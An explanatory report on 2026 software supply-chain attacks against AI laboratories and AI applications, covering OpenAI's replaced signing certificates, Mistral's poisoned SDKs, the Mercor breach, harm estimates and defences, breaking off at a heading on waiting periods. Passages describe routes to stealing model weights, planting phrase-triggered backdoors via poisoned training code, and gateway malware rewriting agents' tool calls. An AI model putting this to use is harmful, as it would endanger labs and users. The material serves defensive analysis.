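AI laboratories install packages from the same public registries as everyone else, so the attacks of 2026 reached them too. Malware on a laboratory's machine may find source code, training data, users' data, or the keys used to sign its software, as well as model weights, the laboratory's best-known asset.

| Asset | How a poisoned package could reach it | What happened in the 2026 incidents described below |
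|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Malware runs in a training or inference job, or steals a credential for the system that stores the weights | No confirmed theft |
| Training code and methods | Malware steals a developer's access to source repositories | Attackers got into some of Mistral AI's repositories, but the company says they were not core ones |
| Training data | Malware steals cloud credentials from the laboratory or one of its suppliers | The data supplier Mercor confirmed a breach, but the loss of laboratories' data is unconfirmed |
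| User data | Malware runs in a live service or gateway, or steals a database password | OpenAI found no evidence of access, and Mistral denied that there was any |
| Product-signing keys | Malware runs in the job that signs a release, or finds a key in a repository | OpenAI replaced its keys twice as a precaution |
| Integrity of models and software | Attackers use a stolen publishing token or signing key, or alter training code or data | Attackers published malicious versions of Mistral's SDKs, but there is no confirmed tampering with a model |

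### OpenAI's signing certificates

Mac apps carry a digital signature that shows who made them. Apple also checks apps for malware before approving them, a step called notarization. A thief with OpenAI's signing certificate and notarization credentials could make malware look like an official ChatGPT app.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how an attacker came close to getting a certificate used to sign the company's Mac apps. On 31 March 2026, a GitHub Actions workflow used in the signing process downloaded and ran a malicious version of the JavaScript package Axios. The workflow had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and two versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

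OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of when the job ran the malware and loaded the certificate. The company replaced the certificate anyway, which was sensible because the owner of a key can't tell whether somebody else has a copy.

It blamed a misconfigured workflow. The workflow identified a component by a movable tag instead of an exact commit, the same weakness that the Trivy attackers exploited. The workflow also had no minimum release age, a setting that makes a package manager ignore very new versions.

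OpenAI arranged with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate, so macOS would stop a fake app unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI waited until 8 May to revoke the certificate because revocation could also stop people from installing genuine copies of its older apps.

Five days after that deadline, OpenAI disclosed a second incident. According to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the Mini Shai-Hulud worm had infected two employees' devices. OpenAI then saw unauthorised access to some of the internal source repositories those employees could reach, from which the attackers took what it calls "limited credential material". OpenAI found no theft of other information or code, no access to user data and no misuse of the stolen credentials.

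The affected repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products on Windows, macOS and iOS, and the company lists Android keys as affected too. OpenAI doesn't say whether the certificates were among the stolen credentials. It replaced them all, and Mac users had to update their apps for the second time in about a month. A review of past notarizations found no software signed without authorisation.

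After the Axios incident, OpenAI had started introducing stricter package settings, including a minimum release age. The two infected devices had not yet received these settings, which the company believes would have prevented the download.

These findings come from OpenAI's own investigations, for which it hired an outside forensics firm. Neither post mentions model weights, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had compromised its "intellectual property", which presumably includes them. The location of the signing certificates is worrying because OpenAI needs them only when it releases an app, yet they were in repositories that an intruder could reach from two employees' devices.

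### Mistral's SDKs and source code

At Mistral, the damage spread to the company's users. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) attributes the malicious releases of its SDKs to the worm and reports that a developer's infected device was involved. SafeDep's early analysis left open whether the malicious npm versions worked. According to the advisory, none of the nine did, because they all referred to a missing file, but the Python version worked and stole users' credentials.

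According to the advisory, there was "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". But Mistral confirmed to journalists that the attackers had compromised a "codebase management system", according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The company said they had not reached its core repositories, hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments. Both statements can be true only if "global infrastructure" excludes the codebase management system.

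TeamPCP claimed to have taken much more. It offered about 450 repositories, or 5 gigabytes, for $25,000 and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them within a week. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* lists 24 of the repositories, including `mistral-finetune-internal`, `chatbot-security-evaluation` and `pfizer-rfp-2025`. The last name suggests a bid for work from the drug company Pfizer. The advertisement included no samples or technical proof.

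The attackers did provide an extract elsewhere. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* reports, citing Mistral's spokesperson, that the extract contained code for managing customers, API subscriptions and billing. This makes it more likely that the attackers had some private code, but it doesn't confirm the full list.

Even TeamPCP's own figures, five gigabytes across 450 repositories, are probably too small to include a large model, whose weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes. The average of about 11 megabytes per repository is plausible for source code. Mistral also gives away the weights of many of its models. For such a company, the private code for training and running models may be more valuable to a competitor than some of the weights.

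In September, a seller called "mrwho" claimed to have breached Mistral again and offered what was supposedly its full source code. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Mistral denied anyone had broken into its systems. TechRadar's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* found at least four repository names in both the May and September lists, so the seller may have been reselling the earlier material. Files dated after 12 May would support the claim of a second breach, but nobody has produced any. Mistral has not said whether the code on sale is genuine.

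### Mercor and the laboratories' training data

A laboratory can also lose data when one of its suppliers runs a poisoned package. Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A laboratory's orders from such a supplier could reveal which skills it wants its next model to have and how it plans to teach them.

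Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI, said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the March attack on LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026). The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats, calls Mercor the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign.

In June, Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) told its contractors that the incident had affected their personal information. The letter wrongly describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool". That description fits Trivy, the scanner through which the attackers probably reached LiteLLM. The mistake is small, but anyone who relied on the letter might look for the wrong software on their own systems.

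An extortion group calling itself Lapsus$ published samples of data it said it had taken from Mercor. Nolan reports that the samples appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It is unclear how the group got the data, or whether it was really Lapsus$. According to Benzinga, researchers note that several criminal groups now use the name, and they think TeamPCP or an associate was the more likely culprit.

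| Subject | Confirmed | Claimed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Mercor links the breach to malware in LiteLLM | |
| People's data | Contractors' personal information | Plaintiffs allege that it included interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers |
| Company data | | Lapsus$ claims up to 4 terabytes in total, including 939 gigabytes of source code according to SANS Internet Storm Center |
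| Laboratories' data | | Nolan cites unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects |

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. Benzinga reports that OpenAI continued its Mercor projects and said the breach had not affected its users' data. The evidence does not establish The Next Web's further suggestion that the attack exposed the methods used to train leading models. Meta's pause shows that it took the risk seriously, but a customer would have reason to pause before it knew what the attackers had taken.

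Contractors and job applicants soon sued Mercor. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports at least seven class actions by 23 April. Some complaints go beyond the breach. For example, plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor disputes the claims and calls them speculative. Meta also confirmed its pause to the Journal.

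Bloomberg Law reports that in another proposed class action, five plaintiffs accuse Mercor, LiteLLM and a company called Delve of negligently failing to protect workers' and applicants' personal information. If the case against LiteLLM succeeds, the makers of an open-source package could be liable for data that an attacker took from one of its users.

### The dispute over LiteLLM's certification

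Delve is in that lawsuit because it had helped LiteLLM obtain security certifications. LiteLLM advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certification, according to TechInformed. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an independent auditor assesses whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Companies often ask for such documents before they buy software.

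Digital Today, summarising a TechCrunch report, describes accusations that Delve misled customers about their compliance by generating fake data and using auditors whose reviews were only a formality. Delve's founder denied the accusations. On 20 March 2026 the company said that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the final reports. Delve offered its customers free re-audits on 24 March, the day attackers poisoned LiteLLM.

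LiteLLM left Delve within a week of the attack. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that the company would seek both credentials again through Vanta, a Delve competitor, with auditors of its own choosing. It has since obtained a new SOC 2 Type 2 report, according to LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

The accusations against Delve don't explain how the attack happened. A thorough auditor might have noticed the unpinned scanner and long-lived tokens in LiteLLM's pipeline. But SOC 2 auditors mostly check that a company follows its own stated controls, and those controls may not cover which tools can read a publishing token. A laboratory that wants to know whether a supplier's releases are safe therefore has to ask the supplier directly about its release pipeline.

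### From a developer's machine to the weights

Stolen weights would let a thief run a laboratory's model without paying for it, remove its safeguards or study it for weaknesses. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), an early and detailed study by the American research institute RAND, identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, with supply-chain attacks as one category. It set out five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. It recommended keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access.

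Malware in a package installed on a developer's machine runs with the developer's permissions. Some researchers need access to start training jobs, inspect the results and load finished models. Malware on their laptops could use that access, or steal their credentials and let the attacker use them from elsewhere.

Malware could also reach the model weights indirectly, by changing code. Suppose a developer has no access to the weights but can edit the program that trains the model. An attacker who takes over her account could add a few lines to that program. If the change gets through review, the training system will run it with access to the weights.

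A poisoned training library could reach model weights without a compromised laptop or a stolen account. If a laboratory had installed the poisoned version of PyTorch Lightning on its cluster, the malware could have run inside a training job, which needs write access to save the weights. Controls on which employees can open the weight files would not have stopped the malware.

The main objection is that laboratories protect weights separately from ordinary development work. They can keep the weights on a different network, require two people to approve access and limit how fast data leaves. Anthropic announced the last two when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The commitments in OpenAI's May 2026 post apply to earlier stages of an attack and include stronger protection for credentials in its build pipelines and checks on where new packages came from.

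Limits on outgoing data can help protect model weights because the weights are so large. Malware can send out a publishing token in an instant, since it is only a short string of text. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending that much takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, or more than nine days at a tenth of that speed, and somebody may notice in that time. But these limits help only if the attacker can't switch them off, and the October attack on LiteLLM showed how a single owner's token can override several controls at once.

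The known incidents confirm the first part of the route. At both OpenAI and Mistral, attackers infected an employee's device and got into source repositories. Attackers stole GitHub's internal repositories the same way in May 2026. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026) identifies the poisoned editor extension used in that theft as a compromised version of Nx Console. The Hacker News (2026) quotes GitHub as saying it had no evidence that the attackers had reached customer information stored outside those repositories.

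Meta also lost code from GitHub, according to Cybernews' *Personal data stolen from Meta's GitHub* (October 2026). Attackers used an employee's stolen credential to take business data, including product code, and personal information about roughly 1,500 people, mostly Meta employees. Meta says the attackers did not breach its internal systems. It is not known how they stole the credential, so the theft may not have involved a package, but it shows how much an attacker can reach with one developer's credential.

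None of these companies reported a theft of weights. This fits the objection that the weights are behind separate controls, but it is weak evidence that those controls work, because nothing in OpenAI's or Mistral's account suggests that the attackers tried to reach the weights. The attackers also made themselves easy to find by publishing malicious packages and advertising what they had stolen. A spy who wanted a model would have good reason to use the same infected laptop quietly for months, and might never appear in a public incident report.

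The separation may also be less complete than a laboratory thinks. OpenAI had good reason to keep its signing keys away from ordinary development, yet it had to replace them twice in two months. Weights probably get stricter protection than the keys for a desktop app, but the laboratories haven't published enough for an outsider to confirm that.

### Tampering with a model before release

An attacker who reached the training system could alter a model instead of stealing it. Malware in a data-processing package could add examples that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. Malware in the training library could add the same examples while the library passes data to the model, leaving the stored files unchanged. The laboratory would then release the altered model as its own.

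An attacker who tampers only has to send in a small change and does not have to move a terabyte out unnoticed. Tampering is harder in other ways, because the attacker must know enough about the training process to produce a particular behaviour, and the change must survive later training and the laboratory's tests. A general-purpose credential stealer does none of this, but stolen training code would help an attacker by showing where to make the change.

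An attacker who could edit files at a data supplier such as Mercor might also alter training examples before a laboratory received them. The claims about Mercor concern theft, and nobody has alleged that attackers altered data there.

OpenAI reported after both incidents that its published software contained no unauthorised changes. Checking a model is much harder. A developer can rebuild an app from clean source code and compare it with the published version, but a laboratory would have to repeat the training run to get a clean model for comparison. Even then, the weights could differ without any tampering, because small variations in the order of calculations on GPUs can add up over a long run.

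## How the risk compares with ordinary software

OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates because of attacks on Axios and TanStack, which are ordinary JavaScript packages. AI software usually depends on many such packages and a few AI ones, so attacks on AI packages add to a risk that every developer already has. How much they add depends on how many machines the malware reaches and what it finds there.

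### A simple model of harm

For a credential stealer hidden in a package, the expected harm is roughly the product of four factors:

```
expected harm = installations that run the malware
              × share of them with useful secrets within reach
              × damage those secrets allow
              × chance that a thief uses them before they stop working
```

The number of installations grows with the package's popularity, the length of the exposure window and the share of users who install the newest version. The next two factors depend on who uses the package and where they run it. The last depends on whether the thief uses the secrets before their owner revokes them.

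So far, attackers have tested stolen secrets quickly, while owners have been slow to replace them. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) reports that in the spring Wiz saw attackers start testing them within as little as 24 hours. In the October attack on LiteLLM, they started after about four and a half hours. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that some keys stolen in March still worked when the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont tested them nearly five months later, although the organisation concerned had insisted that it had replaced them.

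Multiplying averages like this probably understates the harm, because the factors are correlated. A build machine installs packages all day, often takes the newest version, and may hold publishing tokens. A few installations can also cause most of the damage. Attackers needed only one infected machine at Intercom to poison a second popular package.

The exposure windows also allow a rough estimate of one developer's risk. The malicious LiteLLM releases of 2026 were available for 256 minutes in total, or 0.05% of the year. A developer who did a fresh, unpinned install of LiteLLM once a week, at random times, had about a 2.5% chance of installing one of them. The same calculation for Axios, whose malicious versions were available for about three hours, gives 1.8%. A build pipeline that installed the newest version of both packages every hour would have installed malicious versions in all three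 attacks.

### Working through the October attack

Help Net Security cites Socket's figure of about 23 million LiteLLM downloads a week, and reports that version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. From these numbers one can estimate how many installations to expect in the window:

- 23 million downloads a week is about 137,000 an hour.
- At that rate, 104 minutes would bring about 237,000 downloads of all versions.
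- Wiz's count of the malicious version, which Martin reports, was about 49,000, or nearly 21% of that total.

In March the share was much higher, at 40 to 50% by PyPI's estimate. More users may have pinned their versions after the first attack, but nobody has shown this, and the two percentages come from different sources.

The October percentage is rough because it divides one company's count by another's, and the two may not treat automated downloads the same way. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), Wiz took its number from ClickPy, a public tool for exploring PyPI's download records, and put the quarantine three minutes earlier. The weekly average also doesn't distinguish between Wednesday lunchtime in Europe and Sunday night. If installations run above average at midday on a workday, the true share was below 21%.

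### Why downloads are not victims

Some downloads involve no user. Mirrors copy every new release, and security companies download new files to scan them. A mirror that copied all of version 1.107.0 would have downloaded seven files, one for each build. These automated downloads distort the counts most for obscure packages, such as the fake DeepSeek ones, where mirrors accounted for as many downloads as pip did. They can't account for much of a total as large as 49,000.

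Repeated builds probably inflate that total far more. FutureSearch counted 32,464 downloads of LiteLLM 1.82.8 during the 46-minute window in March. Pip made 23,142 of them, and FutureSearch treated each of those as a separate environment where the malware ran. That may be nearly right, because many pipelines create a new environment for every run. But a pipeline that runs 50 times exposes much the same secrets each time, and its owner should be counted as one victim.

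Wiz's count of 49,000 leaves out other machines, because a company can download a package once and pass it to hundreds of its own machines from an internal copy. It also excludes the malicious Docker images, which stayed up longer than the PyPI package. However, LiteLLM (2026) reports that enterprise customers who used its private release were not affected.

Early estimates can be off by even more. In March, TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details* repeated a claim that as many as 500,000 people had downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM. At the package's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, all versions combined would have been installed only a little over half that many times while the malicious ones were available.

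### Four attacks on ordinary software

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies use to monitor their networks. Attackers got into SolarWinds' build system and added a backdoor to official Orion updates released from March 2020. The US government identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Up to 18,000 customers installed a backdoored update. The attackers then chose whom to pursue, and by the White House's count they broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1% of those they could have reached. The security company FireEye exposed the campaign in December, after investigating a theft from its own network.

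The attack on xz, a compression library found in most Linux systems, took more than two years to prepare. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent that time earning the trust of the library's maintainer, then released two versions with a hidden backdoor in February and March 2024. On some systems, the backdoor would have let whoever held a particular key run commands through SSH, the usual service for remote logins. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and found the cause. By then, the two versions had reached mostly test editions of Linux.

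In September 2025 a message pretending to be from npm tricked the maintainer of chalk and debug, two small JavaScript packages, into giving away his login. The attackers added malicious code to 18 packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads. The code changed the recipient of cryptocurrency payments made in web pages, but didn't look for credentials. By one count, the attackers made about $600.

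In March 2026, attackers whom Google linked to North Korea used a hijacked maintainer account to release versions of Axios that installed a remote-control program. Axios has about 100 million weekly downloads.

| Attack | Reach | Time until exposed or removed | Access gained | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers | Almost nine months | A backdoor on network-monitoring servers | Break-ins at nine US agencies and about 100 companies |
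| xz, 2024 | Mostly test editions of Linux | About five weeks | Remote commands on some systems | None known |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | Over 2 billion weekly downloads | About two hours | Control over some cryptocurrency payments | About $600 |
| Axios, March 2026 | About 100 million weekly downloads | About three hours | Remote control of the machine | OpenAI replaced certificates; no full count |
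| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 15 to 20 million weekly downloads | 2 hours 32 minutes | Credentials, and a backdoor on some machines | A breach at Mercor; other cases below |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 23 million weekly downloads | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Credentials, and a means of running more code | Attackers tested stolen keys; no organisation had confirmed a breach by 26 October |

How widely an attack spreads is a poor guide to how much damage it does. The attack with by far the most downloads earned the attackers almost nothing, while the costliest, SolarWinds, had only thousands of installations. SolarWinds did so much harm because the attackers had months to work and chose their victims carefully. The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM had only hours, but the credentials they stole could remain useful for months.

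General-purpose packages also reach more machines than AI packages do. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that LiteLLM was present in 36% of cloud environments, a large share for a tool of its kind. Wiz found the packages involved in the chalk and debug attack in 99% of environments, and the malicious versions got into about one in ten within two hours.

If Axios has about four times as many downloads as LiteLLM, an attack of the same length on LiteLLM does as much harm only if its average installation is worth four times as much to the attacker as an Axios installation. A gateway that holds a whole organisation's keys could easily be worth that much, but a laptop where LiteLLM was installed as a dependency of something else probably isn't, because malware in Axios could read the same files there.

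### What the stolen archive contains

In August 2026, security companies obtained some of the data TeamPCP had stolen in March. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153-gigabyte compressed archive of 433,909 files. The company traced 118,829 of the files, each a record of secrets and settings from a build machine, to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK (2026) gives similar totals of more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 "pipelines". The second figure is probably a count of files, since it nearly matches Hudson Rock's, and one pipeline can produce many files.

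The dates in the data show that most of these organisations were exposed through Trivy, a security scanner and an ordinary development tool. Both companies instead present the exposure as the result of the LiteLLM attack, and GitGuardian (2026) attributes all of it to a 40-minute window on PyPI. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 of them (95%) first appeared before 24 March, the day attackers poisoned LiteLLM. The earliest record is from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious version of Trivy came out.

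At most 103 of the organisations in SOCRadar's records first lost data on 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack. The attack may have harmed more organisations than that. Some already in the records could have lost more secrets that day, and the records may be incomplete. They also come largely from build machines, so they would miss many of the laptops and servers where people run LiteLLM.

An organisation's appearance in the archive doesn't prove that it was breached. CloudSEK recommends the words "potentially exposed" unless somebody has verified that a credential was stolen or used, but TechRadar reported CloudSEK's totals as compromises. Volkswagen is listed with 2,242 pipeline runs and no secrets, and another organisation's 3,459 secrets came from six files. CloudSEK adds in its *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) that its "secrets" column is not a count of unique or confirmed stolen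 credentials.

The totals could also be too low. Many files contain working passwords but no email address, domain or server name, so nobody can warn the passwords' owners. Files that do include these details can still be attributed to the wrong company. Hudson Rock found a file with a SiriusXM email address that came from the systems of AdsWizz, a SiriusXM subsidiary.

The archive has about 48 files for each domain, which gives some idea of how much repeated builds inflate a download count. If the 49,000 downloads of LiteLLM in October had repeated as often, they would represent only about 1,000 organisations. The real number is probably higher, because the October attack lasted less than two hours, which left less time for repeats than the five days of builds in the archive.

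### Confirmed break-ins

Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* names six organisations harmed by the campaign and uses the files in the archive to infer how the attackers probably got in. The evidence is stronger for some organisations than for others, and much of it comes from Vect, a ransomware group that announced a partnership with TeamPCP.

| Organisation | Probable route | What is known | What only the criminals claim |
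|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | LiteLLM, by its own account | A breach of contractors' personal data | 4 terabytes stolen |
| European Commission | Trivy | Theft of about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a cloud account | |
| Cisco | Trivy | News reports of stolen source code | |
| Telnyx | Trivy, according to PyPI | A poisoned SDK, but no breach of its platform or customer data | |
| Guesty, which makes property-management software | Cloud keys from its build pipeline | Secrets in the archive | 700 gigabytes stolen, including 4 million emails |
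| S&P Global | Cloud keys from a build workflow | Secrets in the archive | 250 gigabytes stolen |

Only Mercor has publicly traced its breach to LiteLLM. For Guesty and S&P Global, the archive supports the claim that attackers had usable keys, but it doesn't show how much they took. There must be other victims who have kept quiet or don't know they were attacked. FutureSearch, whose engineer discovered the March malware on his own laptop, was infected but reports minimal damage and no leak of its users' data.

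The stolen data has since spread to more criminals, who may try any keys that the owners never revoked. SOCRadar saw a broker on the messaging service Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of it, and reports that Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used TeamPCP's credentials. A rival group, ShinyHunters, broke into TeamPCP and copied some of its stolen material, according to Pluto Security's *The Fall of TeamPCP* (2026).

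### The police totals

When Australian police announced the TeamPCP arrests in August, they estimated that the group's malware had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of more than half a million credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. They put clean-up costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. These totals, from the transcript on ramimac.me, cover the whole campaign, not just LiteLLM.

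Pluto Security points out that the police's figures almost exactly match those that TeamPCP's leader gave in an interview on 9 May. It thinks the police most likely relied on the same public reporting as everyone else rather than measuring for themselves. At least one such figure was circulating before the interview. Dream Group's *How a Security Scanner Took Down the AI Supply Chain* reports that by 24 March the security company Mandiant had counted more than 1,000 affected cloud-software environments. The attackers may therefore have taken their figures from the press, and the police may have taken theirs from the press or the attackers.

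The timing supports Pluto's explanation. Police had searched the suspects' homes the day before, and had not finished reviewing the 100 terabytes they seized from one address. Their estimate of 1,000 organisations was less than half the number of domains Hudson Rock had published two weeks earlier. The agreement between the police and the attackers therefore adds little support for the counts of victims and credentials.

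The amount of data is better supported, since SOCRadar puts the archive's uncompressed size at about 340 gigabytes. The $200 million cost estimate has the least support, because the police gave no breakdown. Spread over 1,000 organisations, it would average $200,000 each, which is believable for a company that has to replace every credential and rebuild its servers.

### What an AI application adds for an attacker

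A company that runs an AI application has the same kinds of databases and cloud accounts as any other software company. The application adds four things an attacker could exploit.

| What the attacker gains | Has it happened through a poisoned package? |
|---|---|
| Use of paid models at the victim's expense | Partly: attackers tested stolen cloud keys for access to models |
| Stored prompts and answers | No confirmed case |
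| Control over the answers users receive | Not through a gateway or SDK, but attackers have poisoned models to do it |
| Control over the actions of the application's agents | Not in a live application, but malware has used developers' own coding assistants |

Model bills run up with stolen keys are the best-documented loss, because criminals already resell stolen AI access, a practice called LLMjacking. They are also the easiest loss to limit, because a key's owner can cap spending on it and cancel it.

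Losing stored prompts can be worse than losing keys, because a company can replace a stolen key but can't make a customer's conversation with a medical or legal assistant private again. Logs may also contain keys. On 18 March 2026, six days before the first attack, LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy users' API keys, unencrypted, into its spending logs. The October malware searched gateway databases, but nobody has reported that it took conversations.

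Malware in a gateway could also change what passes through it. The gateway passes each answer from the model provider to the application, which normally cannot tell whether the text has been changed. A shopping assistant could start recommending a fraudulent site even though the model was working correctly. The attackers behind the poisoned GGUF models attempted something similar, but through a model's template rather than a gateway.

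If the application is an agent, malware that alters the model's answers can also change what the agent does. The model calls a tool by writing a structured request, such as one to send an email or issue a refund, and the application carries it out. Malware that rewrote the request could therefore use the agent's permissions without stealing a password. Attackers have shown interest in agents' tools. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes attempts to reach the tools connected to LiteLLM gateways. These attempts exploited a flaw in the gateway, which accepted any login token, even a single character, rather than a poisoned package.

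### Whether laboratories face a greater risk

The argument that AI laboratories face a greater risk is mainly about what they have to lose. In the model above, revoking a stolen key reduces the last factor to zero. A laboratory can't do the same for model weights, training data or research code, because it can't take back a copy once a competitor or a foreign government has one. Many other developers also use a laboratory's SDKs and models, so a compromise there can spread in a way that a breach at a hotel chain can't.

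The known incidents, however, give little reason to blame AI tooling. Neither of OpenAI's incidents came through an AI package, and Mistral's probably didn't either. The damage these laboratories have confirmed, such as stolen source code and replaced certificates, is also damage an ordinary software company might suffer. The attack through LiteLLM did reach the laboratories' supplier Mercor, but nobody has confirmed what the laboratories lost there.

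AI laboratories probably face a greater risk than most software companies because what they hold is more valuable. They therefore have reason to worry about every package on a developer's machine, but the evidence doesn't support singling out AI packages.

### Whether applications face a greater risk

An AI application has all the risks of ordinary software and some additional ones, so it can hardly be less risky than the same application without AI. People disagree about how much risk AI adds. Those who think it adds a lot can point to a gateway that keeps many providers' keys in one place and that attackers poisoned twice in seven months. They can also cite how quickly the October attacker went looking for AI models to use.

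The best evidence on the other side is the stolen archive, which came mostly from Trivy and so indicates what attackers find in build pipelines of all kinds. Of SOCRadar's 2,188 organisations, 321 had exposed Amazon cloud keys, 481 private keys, and 157 OpenAI keys. Attackers had thus already obtained plenty of AI keys through a general-purpose scanner, along with many credentials that could do more damage.

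The damage so far supports the same conclusion, since Trivy has more confirmed victims than LiteLLM. But LiteLLM's exposure in March lasted hours, while attackers had days to use stolen Trivy access, and organisations may not know which of the two exposed them. The comparison also reflects little of the risk from control over agents. Attackers have barely begun to exploit that control, but it will matter more as companies give agents more authority.

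The additional risk depends heavily on how an application is built. A website that summarises documents, with one provider's key and a spending limit, gives a thief little more than any other website would. The added risk is much greater for a customer-service agent that can read accounts and issue refunds, and that shares a gateway with the rest of the company. Malware in that gateway could let an attacker act on customers' accounts without breaking into the database that stores them.

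## Which defences would have stopped which attacks

People who install packages can control which versions they install, which secrets malware would find and how long stolen secrets keep working. Controls on new versions would have worked best against the attacks of 2026, because the attackers who poisoned LiteLLM (twice), PyTorch Lightning, Mistral's Python SDK and Tensorlake all published a new version, and researchers exposed each malicious version within about a day.

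### Controlling which versions arrive

Pinning a dependency limits the installer to one version. Comet, which makes tools for AI developers, scanned all its engineers' machines after the March attack on LiteLLM and found no version newer than 1.82.4. Its customer-facing services ran from pinned container images, so they were not at risk.

A pin protects only the environment it belongs to, so Callum McMahon's did nothing against a plugin that chose its own dependencies.

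Pinning to a hash also protects against an attacker changing the file under an old version number. None of the five attackers tried that, so pinning the version would have been enough. Hashes matter more for components that a build pipeline fetches by tag, because an attacker can move a tag to a different commit, as happened with Trivy. Pinning to the commit hash prevents this.

A private registry is a company's own store of packages, from which all its machines install. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends one with an allowlist, so that it serves only versions somebody has vetted. The vetting protects the company, because a registry that automatically copies everything from PyPI will copy malware too, and may keep serving it after PyPI has removed it.

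Developers who use fewer dependencies have fewer publishers to trust. LiteLLM escaped the attack on Mistral's SDK because it did not depend on that SDK. Cutting dependencies is less help to users who need the poisoned package itself, such as a company that runs LiteLLM as its gateway.

A waiting period, often called a cooldown by developers, makes the installer ignore versions below a certain age. If the limit is seven days, it installs the newest version that is at least a week old.

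### Limiting what malware can do

npm has a setting that skips installation scripts. A pip user can get a similar effect by accepting only prebuilt wheels. Some legitimate packages need their scripts, so a team has to make exceptions for them.

Building in isolation means installing and testing packages in a temporary environment that holds no publishing tokens or cloud keys, so malware that runs there has none to steal. But malware that runs on import, or whenever Python starts, can also run on the server where the package is deployed, and that server needs real keys.

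Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions limit what an attacker can do after stealing them. A narrow token on LiteLLM's agent platform would have let the October attacker propose code changes, but not take over every repository the company had.

Promptly revoking a stolen secret stops it from working. For LiteLLM's users in October, revocation could only limit the damage, but LiteLLM could have prevented the attack by revoking its exposed master key in May. The company draws the same lesson in its analysis, which The Vanguard USA quotes on the risks of "failing to rotate a potentially exposed key".

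### Five attacks compared

The table shows what each defence would have done for someone who installed packages, assuming they had already set up that defence everywhere. "Stops" means the malware would not have run, or would have found nothing to steal. The table omits Mistral's npm packages because their malware failed to launch.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | PyTorch Lightning, April | Mistral's Python SDK, May | Tensorlake, October | LiteLLM, October | Reason |
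|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning to an earlier version | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | The malware came in new versions |
| Pinning to an earlier file's hash | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | As above, and it also catches altered files |
| Seven-day waiting period | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Researchers exposed the malware within about a day |
| Private registry of vetted versions | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | The new version would still have been awaiting approval, unless approval was hasty |
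| Blocking installation scripts | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops | No effect | Only Tensorlake's malware relied on one |
| Isolated builds without secrets | Limits | Limits | Limits | Stops | Limits | The Python malware could run again wherever the package was used |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Stolen secrets open less and expire sooner |
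| Fewer dependencies | Limits | Limits | Stops | Limits | Limits | Programs can call Mistral's API without its SDK, but many users need the other packages |
| Prompt revocation | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | It comes after the theft but can prevent later use |

Blocking installation scripts, though commonly advised, would not have stopped the four Python attacks, because they did not need an installation hook. It is better suited to npm, where worms have relied on such hooks.

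The waiting period would not have protected everyone from the October attack on LiteLLM. Anyone who started the Docker image tagged `latest` got the malicious build, whatever age limit their package installer enforced. Pinning the image to its hash would have prevented this.

### How long to wait

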